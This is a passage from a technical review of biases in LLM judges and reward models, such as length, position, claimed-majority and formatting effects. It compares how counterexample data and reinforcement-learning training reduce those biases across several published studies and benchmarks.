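The counterexamples came from two methods. In the *off-topic response method*, GPT-4 writes a new instruction that resembles the original but asks for something else. For "list 10 things people can do to conserve energy", it wrote a request for 10 ways to reduce water usage. GPT-4 then answers the new instruction, while the better answer to the original comes from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset. In this example, the better answer is a short, plain list about energy, and the worse one is a long, polished list about water.

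In the *erroneous response method*, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answers the original instruction with a deliberate mistake. It may include a false fact, leave the answer incomplete, add irrelevant material, omit something necessary or stray from the request. One answer gives sensible steps for opening an online store but begins by saying the owner needs a physical shop.

Park and colleagues then discarded easy pairs, which both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data got right. Together with the quality checks, this removed about 60% of the data and left 8,504 pairs. The worse answer was off-topic in 3,062 of these and erroneous in 5,442. GPT-4 wrote the worse answer in 88% of the remaining pairs.

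To measure the effect, they trained two judges from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The first was trained on about 268,000 ordinary examples. Most were scores for single answers, and about 72,000 were pairs. The second was trained on the same data plus the counterexamples, which made up about a tenth of its pairs.

### What ordinary data did and what counterexamples added

The table gives accuracy on EvalBiasBench in percent. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, for 160 verdicts in total. Guessing would score 50%.

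| Bias | Verdicts | Llama 3 8B, no judge training | Ordinary data | Ordinary data and counterexamples | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 | 91.2 |
| Concreteness | 28 | 53.6 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 92.9 |
| Empty reference | 26 | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 | 50.0 |
| Content continuation | 24 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Nested instruction | 24 | 41.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 | 91.7 |
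| Familiar knowledge | 24 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| All | 160 | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Ordinary data reduced both concreteness bias and length bias, but made the judge worse on empty references and nested instructions. One possible reason for the empty reference result is that an answer that only asks for the missing text looks unhelpful, and ordinary preference data may contain few cases where such an answer wins. The nested instruction result is less certain, because the drop from 41.7% to 29.2% is only three verdicts.

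Training on counterexamples raised the number of correct verdicts from 106 to 136. Half of the gain came from the empty reference pairs, where errors are arguably closer to misunderstanding than to bias. The gain was only three verdicts on length and two on concreteness, where ordinary training had left less room for improvement.

Training on the counterexamples also helped on more ordinary pairs. The judge's agreement with human choices on MT-Bench rose from 73.7% to 77.9%. Across three benchmarks, the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 79.5% to 89.0%, compared with 85.9% for GPT-4o.

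The large improvement on LLMBar seems to have depended on the off-topic pairs. The method for making them was adapted from the one used for LLMBar's GPTInst set, so part of the test closely resembles the training data. When Park and colleagues left out the off-topic pairs, the judge's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2%. The judge trained on ordinary data alone scored about 69%, if its results on the five sets are combined in the same way, so the erroneous pairs seem to have contributed nothing on LLMBar without the off-topic ones.

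The results for the separate sets fit this explanation. Counterexamples raised accuracy by 18 points on GPTInst and 17 on Neighbor, two sets where the wrong answer responds to a different instruction, but by only 1 point on GPTOut. The judge had learned to check whether an answer addresses the request, but not to resist attractive writing in general. The erroneous pairs mattered more on the other two benchmarks. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 83.3% on HHH Alignment and from 80.5% to 77.1% on MT-Bench, where the score also covers pairs labeled by GPT-4.

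Training on counterexamples improved a reward model less evenly. Park and colleagues trained a new model on counterexamples and some of the original training data of FsfairX, an existing reward model built on Llama 3, then averaged its weights with those of FsfairX. The merged model got 14 of the 17 length pairs right, up from 7, but only 7 of the 12 familiar knowledge pairs, down from 11. Its score on RewardBench's Chat Hard section, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, rose from 65.1% to 80.7%.

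### Counterexamples for named biases

Zhou and colleagues targeted the biases more directly. They started with ordinary preference pairs and picked biases at random from JudgeBiasBench's list of twelve. For biases in the writing, and for gender and race, they left the better answer unchanged and had GPT-4o write additional worse answers. Each had to be plausible, contain a subtle error and prominently display the chosen feature. For the bandwagon, reflection and position biases, they changed the prompt or the order of the answers, as in the benchmark.

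GPT-4o then checked whether the originally better answer was still better, and 11.9% of the new examples were removed because they failed. GPT-4o had also written the examples, so its check might be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated it with Qwen3-235B, which agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of the examples. Two human annotators also reviewed 100 examples that had passed. They found that the better answer was still better in 96, but that the intended feature was present in only 87. Concrete detail was the hardest feature to add, with a success rate of 71%.

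For reward models, the ordinary training objective in this experiment was a *hinge loss*. Let $s(q, r)$ be the score for answer $r$ to question $q$, with $r^+$ as the better answer and $r^-$ as the worse one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - (s(q,r^+) - s(q,r^-))\big)$$

It reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Zhou and colleagues also tried a *contrastive loss*, which compares the better answer with several worse ones at once:

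$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,r^+)/\tau} + e^{s(q,r^-)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(q,\tilde r_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here the $\tilde r_i^-$ are the $n$ worse answers with misleading features, and $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in score. Suppose the better answer scores 3 and the ordinary worse answer scores 2. Without a counterexample, the loss is about 0.13. Adding a padded wrong answer that scores 2.5 raises the loss to about 0.41, which the model can reduce by giving the padded answer a lower score.

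The table compares judges built on Qwen2.5-7B. Within each pair of rows, only the training data differ. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Counterexamples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with features added | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | No | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Generative | Yes | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
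| Reward model, hinge loss | No | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| Reward model, hinge loss | Yes | 75.9 | 77.7 | 14.4 | 88.9 | 63.1 | 71.6 | 71.2 |
| Reward model, contrastive loss | No | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 | 87.4 | 62.3 | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Reward model, contrastive loss | Yes | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |

Training on counterexamples cut the BSR by roughly half in the generative judge and by more than half in the reward models. The choice of loss changed the BSR by only two or three points. A developer who already trains a reward model with a hinge loss could therefore get most of the benefit by changing the data.

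### The cost in general accuracy

After training on counterexamples, the generative judge scored slightly lower on all four general benchmarks, with the largest drop, 3.7 points, on JudgeBench. The reward models show no consistent pattern. Counterexamples lowered the JudgeBench score by 4 points with the contrastive loss but raised it by 2.2 with the hinge loss. If counterexamples by themselves damaged a reward model's ability to judge difficult questions, the score should have fallen in both cases.

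The drawback is clearer when the share of counterexamples goes up. Zhou and colleagues tried between zero and four counterexamples for every four ordinary pairs for the generative judge.

| Counterexamples per four ordinary pairs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with features added | BSR | Average of the four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 64.3 |
| 1 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 62.4 |
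| 2 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 15.1 | 60.6 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 78.9 | 11.1 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 71.3 | 78.2 | 11.9 | 58.2 |

BSR was lowest with one counterexample for every four ordinary pairs. Adding more counterexamples didn't reduce it further, and the average score on the general benchmarks kept falling. The RMB score fell most, from 61.6% with no counterexamples to 53.2% with equal numbers of counterexamples and ordinary pairs. The BSR of 15.1% in the middle row doesn't fit a smooth trend, which suggests that individual training runs vary by a few points. Small differences elsewhere in these tables may also reflect this variation.

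Adding counterexamples hurt reward models less. When the number of worse answers with misleading features rose from one to four for each ordinary worse answer, the BSR fell from 12.2% to 11.3%, and scores on the general benchmarks fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Zhou and colleagues suspect that too many counterexamples dilute the information about quality and make a judge overfit to the misleading features.

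### Ignoring a feature or penalizing it

Padding the worse answer should barely change the accuracy of a judge that ignores length. But the judges trained on counterexamples were more accurate on pairs with misleading features than on the original pairs. The generative judge's accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.4%, and that of the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 77.2% to 83.7%.

When the features were added, the Llama reward model trained on counterexamples corrected roughly 60% of the verdicts it had originally got wrong, compared with about 25% for a version trained on ordinary preferences. The natural explanation is *overcorrection*, meaning that the judge has learned to treat a confident tone or an impressive citation as a sign of the worse answer.

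In Zhou and colleagues' training data, every remark about a majority supports the worse answer. A judge can therefore get all of those pairs right without reading either answer, by choosing the one that the majority rejects.

Length is different because ordinary preference data already contain many pairs in which the better answer is longer. Counterexamples can balance those pairs, hence the name OffsetBias. But ordinary data presumably contain few remarks about what 90% of people prefer, so there is little to balance. Counterexamples with such remarks instead teach the judge a new rule, to reject the answer that the remark favors.

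Park and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that their dataset "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction" and advising against training on it alone. They also say their judge may have improved partly by learning to reject answers with GPT-4's qualities, since GPT-4 wrote most of the worse answers. But the judge's agreement with people rose on MT-Bench, which makes a strong aversion to GPT-4 unlikely. GPT-4 is one of the six models whose answers appear there, and probably the one people preferred most often.

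Overcorrection may not explain all of the extra accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' results. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the test pairs only after the rewriting, so the labels may be slightly more reliable for the rewritten pairs. But the same pairs lowered the accuracy of every judge trained without counterexamples, so this selection effect can't be large enough to hide an ordinary bias.

Moving the feature to the better answer would settle the question.

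| | Feature added to the worse answer | Feature added to the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge favors the feature | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| Judge ignores the feature | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy stays the same |
| Judge penalizes the feature | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |

Neither Park and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report this test for length, tone, citations or layout. The test matters because good answers are often detailed and well organized, and a judge that overcorrects would mark them down. Lukassen and colleagues found that some general models already overcorrect when judging padded answers.

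JudgeBiasBench contains a small version of the test. For gender and race, the training data put the identity statement in the worse answer, while the benchmark puts it in the better one. A judge that had learned to penalize such statements would do badly on those 624 pairs. But Zhou and colleagues report only average scores for the judges they trained. The Llama reward model's average BSR of 9.3% is consistent with identity statements overturning up to 45% of its correct verdicts on these two tests.

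### When the feature appears on both sides

The clearest demonstration that one-sided examples can teach a shortcut comes from a model that checks other judges. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and train a separate *reasoning-based bias detector*. The detector takes the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis, and labels the verdict biased or unbiased. If it finds bias, the judge receives the analysis and judges again, until the detector finds no bias or the cycle reaches a fixed limit.

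The detector was trained on 1,670 analyses written by a stronger reasoning model, which covered biases involving length, position, claimed majorities and emotional tone. In the length examples, the right answer to a mathematics problem was just the final number, while the wrong one included a full solution, so the shorter answer was always right. On a test built the same way, the 8-billion-parameter version of the detector raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.6% to 91.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 22.6% to 87.0%. The gains were smaller for claimed majorities, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 58.8%.

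Yang, Bao and colleagues then reversed the pattern by building one test set in which the longer answer was always right and another in which the majority was always right. A comparison detector, trained on the labels alone without any written analysis, had been highly accurate on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero on the reversed length set. It had apparently learned to call a verdict biased whenever the judge chose the longer answer. The detector that wrote an analysis remained accurate on both reversed sets.

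Like the label-only detector, a reward model gives no reasoning, only a number, so it may be especially likely to learn this kind of shortcut. But the detector saw far fewer examples, and its length examples all followed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues mixed their counterexamples with ordinary pairs, and their reward models still did well on general benchmarks. Those models may have overcorrected somewhat, but a complete collapse is implausible. The reversed sets also tested only whether the detector labeled verdicts correctly, not how the judges' final verdicts changed.

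Another solution is to remove the shortcut from the training data. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to exam questions with two options, and made the majority right in half of the cases. If the majority were always wrong, a model could answer every question correctly by choosing against it, but here that strategy would work only half the time. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, with an extra penalty for following the majority to a wrong answer and no extra reward for agreeing with it when it was right.

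They then tested the model with each cue pointing to the right answer and to the wrong one. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy, in percent, on 246 questions held out from training. In the last row, the "cue" is the first position, so it points to the wrong answer when the right one comes second.

| Cue | Before, cue points to right answer | Before, cue points to wrong answer | After, cue points to right answer | After, cue points to wrong answer |
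|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority (trained) | 71.3 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 68.7 |
| Claimed expert support | 69.5 | 60.5 | 89.4 | 74.0 |
| Irrelevant information | 78.8 | 45.9 | 81.7 | 73.9 |
| Position | 92.3 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

Without any cue, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 80.8% after training. A false majority lowered it to 68.7%, so there is no sign that the model had learned to choose against the majority, which the balanced data was meant to prevent. But its accuracy still depended on which answer the majority supported, with a gap of 9.6 points compared with 8.0 before training. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gap shrank from 7.7 to 3.9 points. With only 246 questions, differences of this size are uncertain.

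After training, the 4B model answers more questions correctly but is about as easily swayed by a majority as before. Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe the result as "genuine epistemic independence", meaning that the cue no longer affects the answer, but this description doesn't fit the 4B model well. The experiment also used exam questions with short options, so it doesn't show how balanced data would affect a specialist judge that compares long answers.

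### Biases outside the training data

A developer can write counterexamples only for biases that somebody has already noticed. Training on counterexamples is much more valuable if it also prevents biases that the examples don't cover.

Zhou and colleagues also trained reward models on the OffsetBias data, which target general errors in attractive answers and whose list of biases overlaps only partly with the twelve in JudgeBiasBench. With the same hinge loss, adding these data lowered the BSR from 33.3% to 29.6% for the Qwen-based model and from 31.2% to 27.7% for the Llama-based one. Counterexamples made from the benchmark's own list lowered the Qwen-based model's BSR to 14.4%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a reason to target specific biases. It also suggests that most of the benefit depends on knowing in advance which biases the test will contain.

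The same caution applies to *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Its judge is Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned on about 16,000 examples derived from JudgeLM's data. One training stage targets bias by varying the order, length, formatting, reasoning style and source of the answers while keeping their meaning the same. The judge then learns through DPO to prefer verdicts unaffected by these changes over biased ones.

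Without this stage, agreement with the labels fell from 76.8% to 75.7% on PandaLM's human-labeled test and from 78.8% to 77.6% on JudgeLM's test. It fell from 71.5% to 68.2% on FairJudge's own benchmark, which was built by the same process as its training data. The stage therefore made the judge slightly more accurate, but these scores don't show that it reduced bias. In the training pairs, the preferred verdict came from a stronger teacher and the rejected one from a weaker judge, and training on such pairs could improve accuracy in general. Yang, Feng and colleagues report no separate scores for length, formatting or the other targeted features, and no test on a bias left out of the training.

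Yang, Bao and colleagues claim that their bias detector generalizes across biases, but their main results cover the four biases on which they trained it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran a stricter test by training only on examples with claimed majorities. The 4B model also became far less sensitive to irrelevant information, with the gap between helpful and misleading cues shrinking from 32.9 to 7.8 points (see the table of cues). Its position gap fell from 51.3 to 24.8 points. But its gap for expert claims grew from 9.0 to 15.4 points, although an appeal to experts is the untrained cue most like an appeal to the majority. In the 1.7B model, the gap for expert claims disappeared. Training against one bias can therefore reduce others, but developers can't yet predict which ones.

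## Are judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason less biased?

Reinforcement learning makes judges more consistent when the order of two answers is swapped, but it is not clearly better at this than supervised or DPO training. There is much less evidence on biases related to length, tone and layout, because developers of reasoning judges have mostly tested for position bias. In the one experiment that varies both the training method and the data, including counterexamples in the training data reduced bias more than training the judge to reason.

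### How a judge learns from its own attempts

A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict matches the known answer. Most such judges learn through *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same item with one another. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

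where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that item. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. It also limits the size of each update and keeps the judge close to the model it started from.

Zhou and colleagues used four attempts per pair. If three are right and earn 1 point each, and the fourth is wrong and earns 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the judge gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

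The reward depends on the verdict, not on the reasons for it. If the better answer is also the longer one, choosing by length earns the same reward as checking the facts. The judge no longer has to imitate a teacher's explanations, but it can still learn to rely on any feature that predicts the right verdict in its training data.

### J1 and the reward for consistent verdicts

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The training needed pairs of answers in which the better one was known, even for open-ended requests, and the team made 22,000 such pairs without human labels. About 5,000 were mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. The other 17,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For these, a model altered the user's request and answered the altered version,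 and that answer was used as the worse one. OffsetBias made its off-topic answers in much the same way.

The researchers tried three ways of handling order when training the 8B judge. The first version was trained on each pair in one random order. The second was trained on both orders and received a point for each correct verdict. The third was rewarded for consistent accuracy, receiving a point only if it was right in both orders.

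The table shows results, in percent, on PPE Correctness (about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions that a program can check) and JudgeBench (350 pairs). EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained with DPO on the same training pairs.

| Judge | PPE, average accuracy over both orders | PPE, consistent accuracy | PPE, verdict changes with order | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | JudgeBench, verdict changes with order |
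|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no judge training | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| EvalPlanner 8B (DPO) | 52.7 | 37.3 | 25.7 | 30.3 | 30.5 |
| J1 8B, one order | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1 8B, both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| J1 70B, both orders | 72.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 20.6 |

All three 8B versions changed their verdicts less often than the base model. On PPE, showing the judge both orders made no difference, while the consistency reward cut the share of changed verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7%. The reward did not raise average accuracy, however. The verdict became stable on about 8 more pairs in every 100, and the figures imply that the judge settled on the better answer in about 5 of them and the worse answer in the other 3.

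Reinforcement learning was also not clearly better than DPO at reducing position bias. EvalPlanner, which was trained with DPO, changed its verdict less often than any 8B version of J1 on PPE, but more often than two of them on JudgeBench. J1's advantage over EvalPlanner is clearer in accuracy.

Training sometimes also reversed the position bias. On JudgeBench, the base model was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. The gap was only 11 to 12 points for the three versions of J1, but two of them did better in the order where the base model did worse. The position bias in those two therefore can't simply be left over from the base model.

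Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1 on the same pairs, rewarding it when it gave the better answer the higher score. Its consistent accuracy on PPE was 53.8%, about 10 points above the best pairwise version at the same size. This measure is stricter for a pairwise judge, which has to pick the better answer in both orders, than for a pointwise judge, which has to be right only once. If the 9.4% of pairs that the pointwise judge scored as ties count as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average of 58.3%. Pointwise scoring removes position bias, but it doesn't seem to make the 8B judge much better at recognizing quality.

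RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers as well as their correctness, is the closest thing in the paper to a test of length or formatting bias. At 8B, the base model scored 54.0%, EvalPlanner 68.1% and J1 73.4%. At 70B, J1 led EvalPlanner by only 82.7% to 82.1%. These scores reflect both judging ability and resistance to style, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from reduced bias.

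Training models to reason in general didn't have the same effect as training them to judge. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same two Llama models on 800,000 examples of reasoning by its large model R1. On JudgeBench, the fine-tuned models had slightly lower consistent accuracy than the original Llama models, at 30.5% against 32.3% for the smaller one and 46.0% against 48.6% for the larger.

### JudgeLRM and the second answer

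J1 built its training pairs so that the right verdict was known in advance. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from *Beyond the Surface*) instead used JudgeLM's 100,000 examples and treated GPT-4's scores as the right answers. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. The judge reasons first and then scores each answer from 1 to 10.

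The reward has several parts:

- The judge earns 2 points for ranking the two answers as GPT-4 did and loses 1.5 for any other ranking.
- It earns 1 point for giving exactly GPT-4's scores, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two scores are off by at most 2 points in total.
- It earns 0.2 points if the ranking is right and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.
- It earns 1 point for the correct format and loses up to 1 for a faulty one.

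If GPT-4 scores two answers 8 and 6, a judge that scores them 9 and 6 in the right format earns 3.8 points, while one that scores them 6 and 8 loses half a point. The judge can use its own reasoning, but it earns the most by reproducing GPT-4's scores, including any that reflect a bias. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid "order, length, style or other bias", but the reward doesn't measure whether the judge follows it.

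This training improved agreement with people more than agreement with GPT-4. The 7B JudgeLRM agreed with 83.7% of GPT-4's labels on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.0% for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning. On PandaLM's human-labeled test, the scores were 78.3% and 73.6%. The advantage over supervised training tended to be larger in categories where more questions needed reasoning to judge, although there were only five categories. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly reduced judgment errors.

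Chen and colleagues tested position bias by swapping the answers in JudgeLM's test. All figures are percentages of pairs.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Shifts toward first | Shifts toward second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 77.1 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 84.5 | 5.4 | 10.1 |

JudgeLRM changed its verdict less often than the base model, entirely because it shifted toward the first answer less often. The base model slightly favored the first answer, while JudgeLRM favors the second by a somewhat wider margin. Chen and colleagues call this "more balanced", which fits the drop in verdict changes but not the wider gap between shifts toward each answer.

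GPT-4's labels alone are unlikely to explain this preference, because the supervised JudgeLM learned from them too and favored the first answer.

The paper reports far higher consistency for JudgeLRM (84.5%) than for JudgeLM (73.5%), but the JudgeLM figure comes from a trial version trained on 3,500 examples. The full training set alone raised JudgeLM's consistency to 82.6%, and the finished 13B version reached 85.0%. Supervised training with swapped copies can therefore make a judge about as consistent as JudgeLRM, although the 13B JudgeLM is the larger model.

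To test whether the judge should reason at greater length, Chen and colleagues added a small reward for reasoning of more than 120 tokens. Agreement with people stayed the same, but the F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3. The study didn't measure length bias in the verdicts.

One of the paper's examples shows why the judge's reasoning is weak evidence that it is unbiased. JudgeLRM compared two sets of study notes on American history. It flagged that one gave 1775 instead of 1776 as the founding date, and chose the other, a list of dated events. This verdict is correct and supported by a real factual check, but a judge that simply favored concrete detail would have chosen the same notes.

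### Later reasoning judges

*FairJudge*, the 2026 judge whose DPO stage targets bias, also has a final GRPO stage, in which Yang, Feng and colleagues had the model judge the same answers in pairwise and pointwise formats and rewarded verdicts that agreed. Without this stage, agreement with the labels fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three tests. On their own benchmark, the finished 8B judge's pointwise and pairwise verdicts agreed only 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for its base model.

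The order of the answers can't affect a pointwise score, so rewarding pairwise verdicts that match pointwise scores might reduce position bias. But this reward doesn't penalize a bias that affects both formats, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer, for example, would be consistent across them.

FairJudge can also skip its reasoning and output only a decision, which cuts the time for 1,000 judgments from almost 17 minutes to 79 seconds. Yang, Feng and colleagues report only a marginal loss of performance. If so, most of what the judge learned in training doesn't depend on writing out its reasoning.

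Other recent work has mainly tried to make judges more capable. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces TIR-Judge, which learns to write and run code while judging, so it can calculate results instead of estimating them. The 8B version beat 32B reasoning judges on PPE. Running code should prevent some judgment errors, but it can't determine how much weight a judge should give to a confident tone. The 2026 conference version of *J1* adds a 32B judge, built on Qwen and trained on both formats, which beat OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks.

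### Method or data?

A reasoning judge may be less biased because of its training method or its training examples. Zhou and colleagues varied both, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. In their full method, they first train the judge on 1,200 examples of reasoning by GPT-4o, 100 for each bias, and then train it with GRPO on ordinary pairs mixed with counterexamples.

The table shows the effect of removing or replacing parts of this recipe. It also includes a judge trained only by supervised fine-tuning, on ordinary preferences and the OffsetBias data. All figures are percentages.

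| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with features added | BSR | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 52.6 |
| Supervised stage only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 | 55.6 |
| Supervised, ordinary and OffsetBias data | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 | 63.6 |
| Both stages, ordinary data | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 64.3 |
| GRPO only, with counterexamples | 71.7 | 76.5 | 12.7 | 60.6 |
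| Full recipe, reasoning by GPT-4o | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 62.4 |
| Full recipe, reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 12.1 | 60.1 |
| Full recipe, reasoning by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.1 | 76.0 | 14.1 | 61.1 |
| Full recipe, verdicts without reasoning | 72.9 | 76.6 | 14.3 | 58.2 |
| Full recipe, no penalty for wrong format | 71.7 | 74.6 | 13.6 | 61.3 |

Training on ordinary data lowered the BSR by 6.2 points, and adding counterexamples lowered it by another 9.9, so the method accounts for almost 40% of the total reduction in BSR. It accounts for much less of the improvement in accuracy. The net loss of accuracy from the misleading features shrank by only 2.2 points with ordinary data, but the features no longer lowered accuracy once the training data included counterexamples.

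All six versions that went through GRPO with counterexamples had BSRs between 10.8% and 14.3%, well below the 20.7% for the version trained on ordinary data in both stages. One of the six had learned in the first stage to give verdicts without reasoning, but its BSR of 14.3% was still lower than that of the judge that had learned to reason but saw no counterexamples.

Zhou and colleagues write that a teacher's reasoning consistently lowers the BSR. With Gemini's reasoning, the BSR differed by only 0.2 points from that of the version without reasoning. GPT-4o's reasoning lowered it by 3.5 points, but results for different shares of counterexamples suggest that training runs vary by a few points. GPT-4o had also written many of the counterexamples, so its explanations may have suited them well. The benefit of reasoning is clearer on RM-Bench, where the version without it scored 51.0% and the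 others about 60%.

The supervised stage alone had almost no effect on bias, but it used only 1,200 examples, so this doesn't rule out supervised training as a way to reduce bias. The judge trained by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary preferences and OffsetBias reached a BSR of 20.5%, about the same as the judge trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary data. Zhou and colleagues did not run supervised training at full scale on their own counterexamples, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 10.8% required reinforcement learning.

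Reinforcement learning also doesn't prevent overcorrection. The judge trained with GRPO alone was more accurate with the misleading features than without them (76.5% versus 71.7%).

### Switching the reasoning on and off

Qwen3 models can answer directly or think first, so the same model can be tested both ways. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two modes in three small versions, none of them trained as a judge. On RewardBench's Chat Hard section, where many of the wrong answers look attractive, thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8%. The 0.6B model stayed below 50% either way, so a model apparently needs a certain level of ability before thinking helps with such pairs.

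They then tested the 4B model on 1,000 RewardBench pairs with misleading features. The first two columns of figures show the consistency of its verdicts, as a percentage averaged over RewardBench's sections. (One caption in the paper calls this accuracy.) The last two show the change in points from thinking, one for the Reasoning section (mathematics and code) and one for the other sections.

| Change to the pair | Without thinking | With thinking | Change in Reasoning | Change in other sections |
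|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 83.4 | 91.3 | +20.0 | +3.9 |
| Claimed majority for one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 | +11.1 | +3.3 |
| Answer attributed to a known model or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 | +10.1 | −0.6 |
| Gender, race or health status mentioned | 87.8 | 93.2 | +11.6 | +3.3 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 89.2 | 93.8 | +12.2 | +2.0 |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9 | 83.5 | +6.8 | +12.4 |

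(The length test covers only Reasoning and Chat Hard, so its last figure is for Chat Hard alone.)

Thinking made verdicts more consistent on average with every change. Except in the length test, the improvement came mostly from the mathematics and code section, where thinking also raised the model's ordinary accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%. A judge that has worked out the solution has less reason to change its verdict, whatever the experimenters add to the pair, so much of the gain in consistency probably comes from fewer judgment errors. When an answer came with a well-known name attached, thinking made the verdicts slightly less consistent in both Chat and Chat Hard.

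The irrelevant sentence, about volunteering at an animal shelter, can serve as a rough control. Without thinking, the model was 2.6 points less consistent after a claimed majority than after the irrelevant sentence. With thinking, the gap was 2.0 points. Thinking reduced the effect of added text in general but hardly changed the extra effect of the claimed majority.

Outside mathematics and code, thinking helped most with length bias. Length bias was still the strongest afterward, since consistency in Chat Hard rose only from 59.5% to 71.9%.

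### Biases that remain in large reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues conclude from JudgeBiasBench that strong reasoning helps generative judges resist bias, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had low overall BSRs. Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model without a separate reasoning mode, had a BSR of 12.4%, nearly as low as o4-mini's 12.3%. The results for individual biases, given as BSRs in percent, show where the reasoning models differ from Kimi-K2-Instruct.

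| Misleading feature | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi-K2-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 9.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 25.4 |
| Claimed majority | 19.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 22.6 |
| Length | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Appearance of reflection | 11.9 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 |

The reasoning models were much less sensitive to order and somewhat less sensitive to a claimed majority. But length overturned more of the correct verdicts of DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini than of Kimi, and formatting affected all three reasoning models more than it affected Kimi. The table shows that a strong reasoning model can still have a length bias, but it can't show that reasoning increases that bias, because these models differ in many other ways.

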